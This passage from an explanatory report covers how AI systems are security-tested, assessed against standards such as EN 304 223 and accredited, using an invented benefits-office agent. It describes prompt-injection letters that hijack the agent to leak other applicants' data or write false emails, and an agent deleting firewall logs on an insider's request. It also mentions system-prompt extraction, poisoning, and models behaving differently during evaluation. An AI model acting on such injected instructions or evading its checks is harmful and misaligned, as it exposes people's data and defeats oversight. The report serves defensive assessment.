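- The exact versions of the model, its instructions, its tools and any filters, together with the settings. Even an accredited testing company can only report on the version it received.
- The attacks, where they came from, and how many people worked on them for how long. The report should also say whether the testers designed any of them for this system.
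- The number of attempts and successes for each kind of harm, with confidence intervals and an explanation of how the testers chose the attempts.
- Runs that crashed or had the wrong settings, and how the testers counted them. In Singh's experiment with the noisy signal, this choice decided whether the interval included zero.
- False alarms, and how much ordinary work the agent still completed.
- What the testers left out, and why.
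- The changes that would make a new test necessary.

The office's report could reduce an invented set of results to one sentence:

> "The agent resisted 98% of 400 attacks and is safe to use."

A better version of the same results would read:

> "The test covered version 14 of the agent, running on the language model released on 3 March. The assumed attacker can send letters and read replies, but cannot see the agent's instructions. None of 300 letters drawn at random from a collection of known attacks put another person's details into a draft, so the success rate for letters drawn this way is below 1% (one-sided 95% limit). Two testers then spent eight days writing new attack letters for this version. Their best letter worked in 9 of 100 new cases chosen at random (two-sided 95% interval: 4% to 16%). Clerks who did not know about the test stopped six of the nine drafts. No runs crashed.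 The filter wrongly flagged 6 of 500 ordinary letters (0.4% to 2.6%), and the agent answered 470 of the 500 correctly. For lack of time, the test left out scanned attachments, instructions in old case files and attacks spread over several letters. The office should repeat the test if the model, instructions, tools or filter change, or if a clerk finds a successful attack."

The short version combines the old letters with the best new one, so the percentage is almost meaningless. If the testers had added 500 more old letters and all had failed, the score would have risen to 99% with no change to the agent.

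The longer version gives the office enough detail to act on. Three of the 100 attempts with the best letter got past both the agent and the clerks, so a thief who had that letter would need about 33 tries on average. That estimate is based on only three successes, but the success rate is high enough for the office to restrict the agent to the letter writer's own case file and test it again before release.

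## How findings became guidance and standards

The benefits office's report describes what its testers did and found, but the manager reading it needs published guidance to judge whether they did enough. In the UK, much of that guidance derives from attack research that the NCSC commissioned for its 2022 machine learning principles.

### Principles built on attacks

The NCSC wanted principles that developers could follow without being specialists in attacks, and asked the engineering company Roke to help. Roke placed one of its ML experts at the agency to work with NCSC staff every day. The team first identified which part of the ML lifecycle an attacker has to reach for each type of attack. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, then attacked a generic ML workflow to find its most vulnerable parts.

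Many attacks that work differently need the same access. For example, an attacker who wants to lower a classifier's accuracy and one who wants to plant a backdoor may both need a way to add training examples. Guarding that point makes both attacks harder, so Roke wrote the principles to protect these shared weak points. It then applied them to its own projects, including a model trained to recognise cancerous growths in CT scans.

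The exercise is reasonable evidence about where to put defences, but much weaker evidence about how well they work. Roke's account contains no success rates for the red team or for the principles that followed, and a generic workflow lacks the guards, habits and odd connections of a real organisation.

The revised principles cover a system's design, development, deployment, operation and end of life. Each comes with goals, a rationale and suggestions for meeting it. An evaluator can use the principles to look for gaps, but the NCSC warns that they are not a "comprehensive assurance framework to grade a system".

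The *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* followed in November 2023. The NCSC wrote them with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other partners, and agencies from 18 countries endorsed them. They are for anyone who provides an AI system, including companies that build on someone else's model. They recommend that providers release a system only after a security evaluation, such as benchmarking or red teaming.

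### The evidence behind the Code

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) turned the guidelines into a draft Code of Practice, which it meant to be voluntary. It also commissioned research to show that a code was necessary. DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* summarises the results:

- Queen's University Belfast analysed 415 sources on the cyber security of AI and found that industry had produced only 28% of them.
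- A risk assessment collected 22 examples of attacks on AI. Most were demonstrations by researchers, and only a few had happened in real life.
- The security company Mindgard found 45 different recommendations in 67 publications.
- In a survey of 350 businesses that used AI or were considering it, 47% had no security practices specific to AI, and another 13% were unsure whether they had any.

When also asked what security features they expected AI companies to build in, 39% of businesses in the survey said none in particular and 33% did not know. If customers don't ask for security, developers have little commercial reason to pay for it, which is a fair argument for a shared set of expectations.

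There is less evidence on whether the recommendations work. The number of publications that recommend something measures agreement rather than effectiveness, and publications often copy from one another. None of the four summaries reports a comparison between organisations that followed a recommendation and those that didn't.

### What changed after the consultation

DSIT published the draft Code on 15 May 2024 and took comments until 9 August. It had 12 principles, each divided into numbered provisions. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so an organisation that claims to follow the Code has to meet every "shall" provision.

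DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 responses. Of the 116 people and organisations that answered the main question, 80% agreed with the plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. The respondents chose to take part, so these figures do not represent AI developers in general.

The objections to the testing provisions had the largest consequences for evaluators. Some respondents found them too detailed, given that no international framework for red teaming existed. DSIT cut them back in the final Code of January 2025, and the later European standard has the same gaps:

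| Draft Code, May 2024 | European standard, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Developers shall release nothing that has not had a security test | Same in substance |
| Developers shall test that models perform as intended | No equivalent |
| Evaluations should include red teaming or other adversarial testing | No equivalent |
| Skilled people should do the testing, from outside if possible | Operators shall test before deployment, and should use independent testers with relevant skills |
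| Developers should run benchmarks throughout development | No equivalent |
| No equivalent | Developers should check whether outputs reveal private parts of the model or its training data |

In exchange, operators gained a duty to test. The draft had left testing mainly to developers, but the final version also requires it of an office that only deploys somebody else's language model.

The provisions on training data changed in line with the research on poisoning. The draft required developers to validate that public data would not compromise their security. Nobody knows how to do that for a web-scale dataset, where a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor. Developers now have to record how they obtained the data and where it came from, and should note the web address and date of each item. If somebody reports a poisoned page, the developer can at least check whether the model was trained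 on it.

DSIT changed the ability to restore a system to a known good state from a requirement to a recommendation, and made publishing cryptographic hashes of model components a requirement instead of a recommendation. It also added a thirteenth principle, on disposing of data and models at the end of a system's life. It declined to add provisions on ethics and bias, which other parts of the department cover.

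Many respondents wanted more detail. When asked whether the draft had enough detail to improve security, 45% said yes, 32% said no and 23% didn't know. DSIT calls the 45% "a majority", but it is less than half. Even among those who said yes, the most common comment was a request for more guidance. DSIT hired the technology company Kainos to write a separate implementation guide, saying it did not want to make the Code itself prescriptive.

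Respondents also complained about cost. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about it, 62% expected the Code to have financial or other effects on them, but very few supplied figures. DSIT believes that a successful attack would cost more than good security, which may well be true, but the consultation produced almost no data to check this.

A smaller group wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory immediately. DSIT kept the Code voluntary and took it to ETSI, a European standards organisation whose documents are free to download.

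### Inside the European standard

ETSI published a technical specification based on the Code in April 2025. It then submitted a revised version for approval as a European Standard, which national standards bodies must adopt in place of any conflicting national standard. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, passed on 8 December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it.

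The standard gives duties to developers, to "system operators" who deploy a system, and to "data custodians" who control the data. One organisation can have several roles. The benefits office has all three for its document classifier, which it trains itself, and is an operator for the language model it downloaded.

The 13 principles fall into five phases. The count below treats a provision as a requirement if it contains at least one "shall":

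| Phase | Principles | Main subjects | Requirements | Recommendations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1–4 | Training staff, modelling threats, limiting permissions, human oversight | 18 | 8 |
| Development | 5–9 | Protecting assets and infrastructure, suppliers, documentation, testing | 22 | 9 |
| Deployment | 10 | Telling users about data use, limits and failures | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11–12 | Updates, logs and monitoring | 3 | 5 |
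| End of life | 13 | Secure transfer and deletion | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | | 49 | 23 |

The standard has 72 provisions in total. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* gives the same number for the April 2025 specification. Six of the standard's provisions cover testing, and only two of those are requirements, compared with 47 of the other 66.

The testing principle shows the difference between "shall" and "should". "System Operators shall conduct testing prior to the system being deployed", so the benefits office cannot skip testing. The office "should use independent security testers", but it could use its own staff and still meet the standard.

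The rules on retraining are less clear. Developers "should" treat a major update as a new model and test it again, which suggests that the office could retrain its classifier every month without a new security test. But developers also "shall" ensure that every model they release to users has had a security test. An assessor could treat each month's classifier as an update, which may not need a new test, or as a new release, which does.

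One design requirement is far more demanding than any of the testing provisions. Developers and operators must ensure that systems are "designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks", but the provision doesn't name the attacks or limit the attacker's resources. No image classifier in the public rankings would meet this requirement if it were read literally, since attackers can still fool the best of them with small changes. The standard also states that AI systems keep a higher level of risk even after an organisation applies controls. An assessor would have to read "withstand" as something like "have reasonable defences against".

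The provision on threat modelling gives poisoning, model inversion and membership inference as examples. Indirect prompt injection, the most serious threat to the office, appears in the introduction but in none of the 72 provisions, so an office that worked only through the provisions could miss it.

DSIT created the category of "affected entities" after respondents pointed out that AI affects people who never use it. But the definition covers those who are "not directly affected" by a system or its decisions, so an applicant whose payment the classifier delays seems to fall outside it. This is probably a drafting mistake, but it matters because the standard recommends that operators support affected entities after a security incident.

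### What other agencies ask of a tester

The most demanding document, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), comes from six cyber agencies in the "Five Eyes" countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US). The agencies want testers of AI agents to build scenarios from a threat model, run each one many times, and vary the agent's tools, its degree of independence and the presence of other agents.

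The agencies bring back red teaming, which the European standard leaves out, and recommend doing it in a closed environment before launch and again at regular intervals. They also recommend simulations in which parts of the system are deliberately made to fail, and repeated checks of whether an agent can get around its filters, monitors and human approvals.

One of their examples would make a simple test. An organisation lets an agent install updates and gives it write access to every file. An insider from outside the IT team asks for a security patch and, in the same message, for the firewall logs to be cleaned up. The agent deletes the logs, because its permissions allow it and nothing checks who asked. A tester could run this without knowing how to write attacks, and a failure would show the owner which permission to remove.

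The agencies acknowledge that the results of such tests can change with small differences in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real use. These limits make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. Models may also behave differently during evaluation, so a good result may not carry over to ordinary work.

They conclude that organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. The benefits office's agent reads personal case files, so on this advice the office should not use it for that work, however well it did in the tests. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC's own summary is a little more flexible. In it, the NCSC recommends starting with small pilots and considers an agent unready if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain what the agent does.

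In the US, NIST is adapting two of its established documents. On 16 December 2025, it released a preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile (NIST, 2025), which applies its Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used list of security outcomes, to AI. KPMG describes the profile as voluntary, with three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and stopping attackers who use AI. The profile was still under discussion in April 2026, when NIST asked participants in its *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) about the profile's priorities.

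NIST is also writing control overlays, which adapt the detailed security controls in its SP 800-53 catalogue to particular uses of AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. NIST removed "AI" from the project's title in October 2026 to comply with an executive order on official vocabulary. The latest text on the project's page is an annotated outline from January 2026, which covers only predictive models such as the office's classifier. US federal agencies already have to apply SP 800-53, so finished overlays could have more influence on them than a voluntary profile.

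The US National Security Agency (NSA) led *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which is for organisations that run AI built by others. It recommends adversarial testing, outside penetration testers, and a full evaluation of each new model version before use. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is mainly about protecting data and tracking its origin.

Several other agencies have published general guides. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) explains attacks to developers in *AI Security Concerns in a Nutshell* (2023). The *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (2023), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has three layers: ordinary security, measures specific to AI, and measures for particular industries. France's ANSSI issued recommendations for generative AI in 2024, and Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) published *Guidelines on Securing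 AI Systems* the same year.

| Document | Date | Legal force | Testing it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* | November 2023 | Voluntary | Evaluation before release, such as benchmarking and red teaming |
| EN 304 223 | December 2025 | Voluntary, unless a contract or law requires it | Testing before deployment; independent testers recommended |
| Five Eyes guidance on agents | May 2026 | Voluntary | Varied and repeated scenarios; red teaming before launch and regularly afterwards |
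| NIST Cyber AI Profile | December 2025 (preliminary draft) | Voluntary | Outcomes to reach; the organisation chooses the tests |
| NIST control overlays | In development | None yet | Adapted versions of existing controls |
| NSA, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | April 2024 | Voluntary | Adversarial and penetration testing; full evaluation of new versions |
| BSI guide | 2023 | Voluntary | Explains the attacks that testers should know |
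| ANSSI recommendations | 2024 | Voluntary | Security audit before the system goes live |
| ENISA framework | 2023 | Voluntary | Assessment of AI-specific risks on top of ordinary security |
| CSA guidelines | 2024 | Voluntary | Security checks before release |

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, and Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. These systems must resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must include measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

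The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. If the benefits office were in the EU, its classifier might well count as high-risk, since documents that pass go straight to payment. The provider would also have to state in the instructions for use what level of cybersecurity it had tested the system against.

The Act doesn't define a unit for that level. One provider could report an attack success rate and another a list of completed checks, and a buyer could not compare them. Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage work on benchmarks and measurement methods, which suggests that suitable ones were missing when the law passed.

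These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

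The delay was partly to allow for late standards. Under the Act, once the Commission has listed a "harmonised" standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for writing the cybersecurity standard, which was still a draft, numbered prEN 18282, at the end of 2025.

EN 304 223 does not fill the gap. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation that the standard supports. A provider that meets all 49 requirements would have useful evidence to show a regulator, but would not be presumed to comply with the law.

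### Good practice without pass marks

None of these documents specifies how low an attack success rate must be, or how hard testers must try before they report one. An office that sends its agent three old attack letters and an office that spends eight days writing new ones would both have conducted "testing prior to the system being deployed". A few respondents to the UK consultation asked for a certification scheme, which would be difficult to run without such requirements.

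The agencies' main answer is that the science isn't ready. Kate, the NCSC's technical director for AI security research, described "clear scientific limitations with testing" in an interview with Powell for BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT. She said that test environments differ from real ones and that nobody can test every capability or weakness of an AI system the way testers examine ordinary software. The question was about the safety of advanced models rather than pass marks, but her reasons apply to both.

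Test results support her view on numbers. If a standard accepted any agent with an attack success rate below 15%, the agent in CAISI's hijacking experiment would have passed under the strongest existing attack and failed under a new one. A developer who wanted the certificate would therefore have a strong incentive to test with the old attacks. An official set of attacks would not help for long, since developers could train against it.

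DSIT also weakened some requirements in the draft Code that did not depend on unsolved research. The draft required organisations to review their security training at least every six months, and DSIT removed the time limit. The draft also required developers to write down attackers' likely motives and routes, and DSIT moved this to the optional implementation guide. DSIT said it did not want to be too prescriptive, which is a judgement about the burden on organisations.

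A standard could require testers to describe their work in much more detail, as the longer version of the benefits office's report does, without setting a pass mark for the model. Organisations can do this now. It would take small firms time and money, but buyers could then distinguish a test that used three old letters from one that involved eight days of work.

Kate concludes instead from the uncertainty that designers should limit the damage a system can do when it fails. An assessor could set a pass mark for some of these limits, such as the rule that the agent may open only the letter writer's own file.

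## Judging a system against a standard

The benefits office has restricted its agent to the letter writer's own case file. Before release, the office asks an assessor whether the agent and the document classifier meet the European standard EN 304 223. The assessor decides whether the office's records and the testers' findings about what an attacker can do satisfy each provision.

Most of ETSI's provisions are only a sentence or two long, so the assessor has to work out what counts as evidence. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives examples for typical organisations. The closest to the benefits office are a local council whose chatbot handles planning applications and a software company that fine-tunes a public model to detect fraud. Organisations can meet the provisions in other ways, so the examples are not a checklist. Sotiropoulos suggests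 using them to draw up a test plan, but leaves it to standards bodies and the certification sector to verify conformity.

The assessment below covers six provisions. All its test results and office figures are invented.

### Correct paperwork and a working attack

Under provision 5.1.2-6, an AI system's permissions on other systems must be "only provided as required for functionality", and someone must have assessed the risk. The office hands over a signed risk assessment, an access policy that limits the agent to one case file per letter, and the software settings that enforce this limit. This evidence meets the provision on paper.

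The assessor asks for a test of the limit on which files the agent may open. A tester writes 50 letters as one made-up applicant and puts another applicant's case number at the top of each. All 50 times, the agent opens the other applicant's file and drafts an email to the tester with details from it. The software takes the case number from the letter, so the sender chooses which file the agent may open. The attack needs no hidden instructions, and a clerk who compares the draft with the file would find that they match.

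The assessor's judgement is "not met", because any sender can give the agent access to any file, whatever the policy says.

The office then requires applicants to send letters through an online account. The software takes the case number from the account and sends replies only to the address on file. When the tester repeats the 50 letters, the agent opens no wrong file. That result alone would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8%, but ordinary code now determines which file opens. The assessor reads the code, confirms that nothing in the letter can affect the selection, and changes the judgement to "met".

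### A successful attack with limited harm

Provision 5.1.2-2 requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks. The assessor interprets this as requiring reasonable defences, including limits on the harm an attack can cause, and states this interpretation in the report because another assessor might be stricter.

Testers write new letters for the repaired agent, version 15. The best one takes control of the agent in 12 of 100 trials. Each time, the agent tries to open other people's files and the software blocks it. But the letter puts false statements into draft emails, such as a claim that the applicant receives a benefit he has never had. He could show such an email to a landlord. The office accepts this risk because the email changes no payment and clerks stop most false drafts.

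The assessor also asks whose information a case file contains. Some files include statements from former partners, with their current addresses, and a violent applicant could use a hijacked agent to get an address. The office moves these statements to a folder the agent cannot open, and the testers confirm that the agent has no access.

With that change, the agent meets the provision. The attack success rate of 12% is higher than the 9% in the office's earlier test report, but none of these twelve successes exposed anyone's details, while the earlier nine exposed another person's.

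### Four more provisions

| Provision | Evidence the assessor wants | Invented result | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.4-3: where human oversight controls a risk, technical measures must support it, and the organisation must verify them | A measurement of how many bad drafts clerks stop | Clerks stopped 41 of 60 bad drafts. Their screen does not show which document each detail came from | Partly met |
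| 5.2.3-3: re-run evaluations on released models | The office's own results for the language model it downloaded | The publisher reported that 3% of AgentDojo's standard attacks worked, but the office measured 7% | Met |
| 5.2.5-2: test before deployment | A report on the exact version that will go live | The office's own testers covered version 15, which is the version for release | Met |
| 5.4.2-1: log system and user actions | An investigator's reconstruction of test attacks from the logs alone | The investigator traced all 20 attacks to a letter, but clerks share a login, so nobody can tell who sent each email | Partly met |

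The office meets the second provision despite the worse result because the provision only requires it to repeat the evaluation. The assessor still uses the 7% when considering the remaining risk.

The office used its own testers, which the standard allows. But Sotiropoulos expects organisations to follow the Code's recommendations unless they don't apply to the type of model. On that view, the office should at least explain why it did not hire outside testers.

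### Deciding on residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its controls. For the classifier it could be large, because documents that pass go straight to payment. A tester working under the forger's conditions gets 4 of 100 altered forgeries past the classifier, while testers with the model's parameters get 58 of 100 through.

The standard has no threshold for either number. Under provision 5.1.3-1.3, operators must apply controls in line with their own risk tolerance, and may take the cost into account. The assessor therefore converts the results into losses. The office's records suggest that about 15 forgers a year make 20 claims each, or 300 in all, and that each successful claim costs £2,000.

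| Assumption | Forgeries that pass | Claims paid | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observed rate is correct | 4% | 12 | £24,000 |
| The rate is at the upper end of its two-sided 95% interval | 10% | 30 | £60,000 |
| Every forger has the model's parameters | 58% | 174 | £348,000 |

These figures are probably too low, since the records include only the forgers that the office knows about.

An examiner could check every document that the classifier passes. At five minutes each, 10,000 documents would take about 833 hours, which costs £20,000 at £24 an hour. If the examiner caught half the forgeries, the check would save £12,000 at the observed rate and £30,000 at the upper limit. The saving exceeds the cost at the upper limit but not at the observed rate, so the decision depends on how cautious the office wants to be.

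The office makes that choice, and the assessor checks that it did so before seeing the results. Otherwise, the office could pick a threshold that it passes. The office had decided in advance to tolerate losses of up to £40,000 a year, measured at the upper limit. The estimated loss of £60,000 exceeds that threshold, but an examiner would reduce it to £30,000, which is acceptable. The classifier therefore only partly meets provision 5.1.2-2 until the examiner starts work. The last row of the table also gives the office a strong reason to guard the file that holds the parameters.

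This kind of calculation works less well for personal data. The office can risk its own money, but when it accepts a small chance of revealing a former partner's address, she bears the risk and has no say in the decision. The standard lets operators apply their "corporate risk tolerance" in both cases, though ETSI notes that they can also have duties under data protection law.

### Who accepts the risk

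The standard does not specify who has to sign. The director of benefit payments is the most suitable person at the office, because she can pay for an examiner or turn the classifier off. The project manager has a deadline to meet, and an assessor who accepted the risk would be judging their own decision. The director should sign a short statement of the risk, the figures behind it and the date her acceptance expires. She should also know that the Five Eyes agencies advise against using agents for work this sensitive.

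The data custodian must also ensure that the system's use suits the sensitivity of its training data. A developer that cannot resolve a threat must tell the operator, who must tell the end-users. The office must therefore tell the clerks that a letter can take over the agent. The applicants do not use the agent themselves, so this provision does not seem to require the office to tell them.

### Changes that reopen the judgement

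The assessor's conclusions apply to version 15 of the agent, with its present tools and sources of data. The report should name the changes that would make them invalid:

| Change | Why it matters | What the office has to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the language model | Letters that used to fail may work | The published evaluations and the search for new attack letters |
| A new tool, such as a search for similar cases | A hijacked agent might reach other people's files | The permission test and the review of possible harm |
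| A new data source, such as reports sent in by doctors | The author of the text is no longer the person whose file is open | The threat model, followed by attacks through the new source |
| A retrained classifier | It may make different mistakes, or have learned from poisoned documents | The forgery tests and the checks on training data |

Organisations must revise their threat modelling when they add or update a setting, and must repeat their data checks when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continual learning. A full security test after a major update is only recommended, so an assessor who wants one should make the judgement conditional on it.

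A judgement can also become outdated even if the system stays the same, when somebody publishes a better attack. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* tells auditors to verify that emerging risks and significant changes both lead to a new or updated independent assessment. The standard also recommends reviewing the threat model regularly. Sotiropoulos takes "regularly" to depend on risk, ranging from continuous or weekly checks for dangerous systems to quarterly or yearly checks for others.

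### Who may assess

Anyone may currently assess a system against EN 304 223, including the organisation that built it. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists developers, organisations that deploy AI and outside firms as possible assurance providers. It reports more than 524 companies in the UK assurance market, of which independent firms are a relatively small part.

ETSI's companion document for assessors, TS 104 216, covers how to evaluate systems against the standard's provisions. It was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Without a common method, two assessors could disagree about whether the office's agent meets the "withstand" requirement, and a buyer would have no agreed way to decide between them.

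Certification is a formal statement that a product, person or organisation meets a standard, while accreditation is a statement that a testing firm or certifier is competent to do its work.

### CREST and the accreditation of testers

CREST, an international non-profit organisation, sets standards for cyber security firms and accredits those that meet them. In 2026 it introduced two kinds of AI accreditation that buyers could easily confuse.

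On 28 July, Simpson (2026) announced a CREST standard for how firms use AI in their own services, with general requirements on governance and an annex on penetration testing. According to CREST's research, 69% of penetration testing providers already use AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* reports that ten firms had gained the penetration testing accreditation by early September. The accreditation does not show that any of them can test a client's AI system.

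The second accreditation, Security Testing of AI, is for that work. In the July post, Simpson describes it as a set of "technology-agnostic requirements" for firms that test AI-enabled systems. CREST launched it on 25 August. Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, reports that CREST examines a firm's expertise, methods, tools, quality controls and the evidence behind its conclusions. The firm must already hold CREST's ordinary penetration testing accreditation or apply for both together. Non-members can apply, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*.

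The tests must cover the whole system, including its data sources, memory, tools and any other systems its outputs affect. That scope would suit the office's agent, whose worst weakness was in the software that chose the case file. But Tarre and Compare the Cloud describe the standard as covering generative AI and systems built on large language models. The office's document classifier is neither, so the accreditation may be weak evidence that a firm can test it.

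The buyer and the testers still have to agree on the threat model and the number of days of testing. A competent firm given two days may miss problems it would have found in eight.

### National schemes

Singapore also plans to accredit the companies that test AI systems, not the products they test. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) describes the non-profit AI Verify Foundation's AI Tester Accreditation Programme. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, announced the programme in May 2026, and it is due to launch by the third quarter of the year.

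The UK government is starting with the people who assess AI systems. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) reports that DSIT considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance. According to BCS's *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance*, the next step is for a consortium to write a code of ethics and a skills framework, which could lead to professional certification.

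UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for firms that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate covers how an organisation runs its AI work and does not give an attack success rate for any system. Neither the accreditation nor the certificate shows that a product meets EN 304 223.

### Are certificates worth having?

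The main argument for certificates is that most buyers cannot test a system themselves. A small charity that buys an agent like the office's may have no security staff and no access to the model's parameters. If a hundred such charities each paid for eight days of testing, most of those 800 days would repeat the same work. One certificate, paid for by the seller, could replace much of this testing.

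A certificate soon becomes outdated because the system changes. If the office obtained a yearly certificate for a classifier that it retrains every month, the certificate would apply to only one of the twelve classifiers used that year. New attacks also make old tests less informative, as CAISI's hijacking experiment showed.

A certificate can also make buyers less careful. Rupinder Pal Singh's *Certified Compliant, Demonstrably Vulnerable* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that has all the required certificates and passes a security review. Weeks later, an employee gets it to reveal its entire system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, in a casual conversation. The office's access policy failed in much the same way.

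The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) warns that overly strict accreditation could also keep out new firms, which might bring more effective techniques. New techniques matter in this field because a test that worked well last year may miss newer attacks.

### Certifying the process and retesting the product

A compromise is to certify how an organisation tests and manages its systems, and to test each new version separately. The certificate would confirm that the office tests every release, keeps usable logs and has someone with the authority to withdraw the agent. A dated report would give the results of the latest test attacks. Buyers need both, because an organisation can follow an excellent procedure and still test with weak attacks.

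ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) specifies how to automate part of this process. When releasing it in January, ETSI (2026) argued that point-in-time audits are no longer sufficient for systems that keep changing. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, helped write the specification. Its *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* explains that the method turns legal and technical requirements into measurable criteria and monitors them continuously.

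Some of the office's requirements would suit this method. Software could check every draft for details from another applicant's file, and test each month's classifier on the same set of forgeries before the office releases it. The requirement to "withstand adversarial attacks" is much harder to check automatically, because the office would still have to pay somebody to write new attacks.

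## How the UK's cyber agency chooses and funds research questions

The benefits office and its assessor are unlikely to work out how to check automatically whether an agent can withstand attacks. The NCSC publishes lists of unsolved problems like this one for outside researchers to work on, and public money pays for some of the work.

### How a question is written

A problem book is an agency's published list of questions for outside researchers. The NCSC released its Research Problem Book on 27 March 2020 to show the kinds of problems it was working on. The Ministry of Defence explains in its *Secure by Design problem book* that it made such a list because it lacks the capacity and expertise to investigate every problem alone, and because outsiders can start on a problem only if they know about it.

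*The Sociotechnical Security Group Problem Book*, from about 2020, shows how the NCSC lays out a research question. The group studies how people and organisations make security decisions, and its book contains nine problems. Each has a main question, a discussion that raises narrower questions, and a passage headed "Importance to NCSC".

The main question of the seventh problem is how to reason about cyber risk under uncertainty. A narrower question is how people can trust intelligent technologies that reach decisions in their own way. The NCSC explains why this matters by saying that more and more organisations want its guidance on assuring such systems, so researchers can see how the agency would use an answer.

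An experiment could test a small part of the main question but could not settle all of it. For example, a researcher could give one group of managers the short version of the benefits office's test report and another group the longer version, then compare how many in each group would release the agent. The NCSC group leaves it to researchers to narrow the question in this way because it does not want to prescribe solutions. It invites anyone interested to email a named member of staff.

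An agency can publish a research question without funding work on it. VeTSS (2024), a UK research institute that works on proving mathematically that software behaves correctly, suggests that researchers cite its problem book when they apply to funding bodies. VeTSS describes the NCSC's problem book as a high-level tool for discussion within the agency, whereas the institutes for secure hardware and industrial control systems use their problem lists to direct research.

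The NCSC has also paid for research through these institutes. O'Neill's *Research Institute in Secure Hardware & Embedded Systems (RISE)* lists four of them, each spread over several universities. The NCSC funded them jointly with the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which pays for much of the UK's academic research in those fields.

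### The AI chapter and AI for defence

In October 2026, the NCSC announced a new AI chapter in its research problem book. Paul J and Brad A introduced it by arguing that the latest AI models are changing what both attackers and defenders can do.

The NCSC is interested both in protecting AI systems, such as the benefits office's agent, from attackers and in using AI to protect ordinary networks. The two need different tests. The 2020 sociotechnical book already touched on both, since another of its problems is how useful machine learning is for analysing security data.

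The NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes a national programme to build AI agents that detect, analyse and respond to attacks. In September, ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reported that an "AI for Cyber Defence" problem book was expected soon as part of the programme. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, told defenders not to copy the way attackers use agents. An attacker loses little if an agent breaks something, but a defender's agent could shut down the organisation it is supposed to protect.

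Chismon wants research on how to prove that supposedly low-risk actions really are low-risk. He gave two examples, which predate the AI chapter and should not be taken as its questions:

- Can AI analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which clients connect?
- Can AI examine a program and show exactly which network calls it could ever make?

The first is difficult because logs record only what has happened. If the benefits office connects to an archive once a year, a month of logs will probably not show it, and an agent that blocks every unused route will cut the office off from the archive.

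The second question covers future behaviour, and no method can answer it exactly for every program. A cautious analysis can instead list every call the program might make, including some it never will. That is enough here, because an agent that blocks only calls missing from the list will not interrupt real work. Researchers could test an AI system's lists on programs whose network calls they already know. They could count missing calls separately from unnecessary ones, because a missing call could stop a service, while an unnecessary one only leaves open a network route the program doesn't need.

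The NCSC also recruits study participants. In October 2025, the Alan Turing Institute's *Contribute to Research on AI and Autonomous Cyber Defence System* (2025) invited people to join a study, run jointly with the agency, on language models in automated defence. One subject of the study was whether existing security documents could make such systems more reliable and easier to interpret.

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two pilots with advanced AI helped find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. That total doesn't show how serious the vulnerabilities were, or how many an ordinary scanner would have found.

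A defensive agent also needs testing for prompt injection, since an attacker can write the web requests, file names and emails that it reads.

### Questions about securing AI

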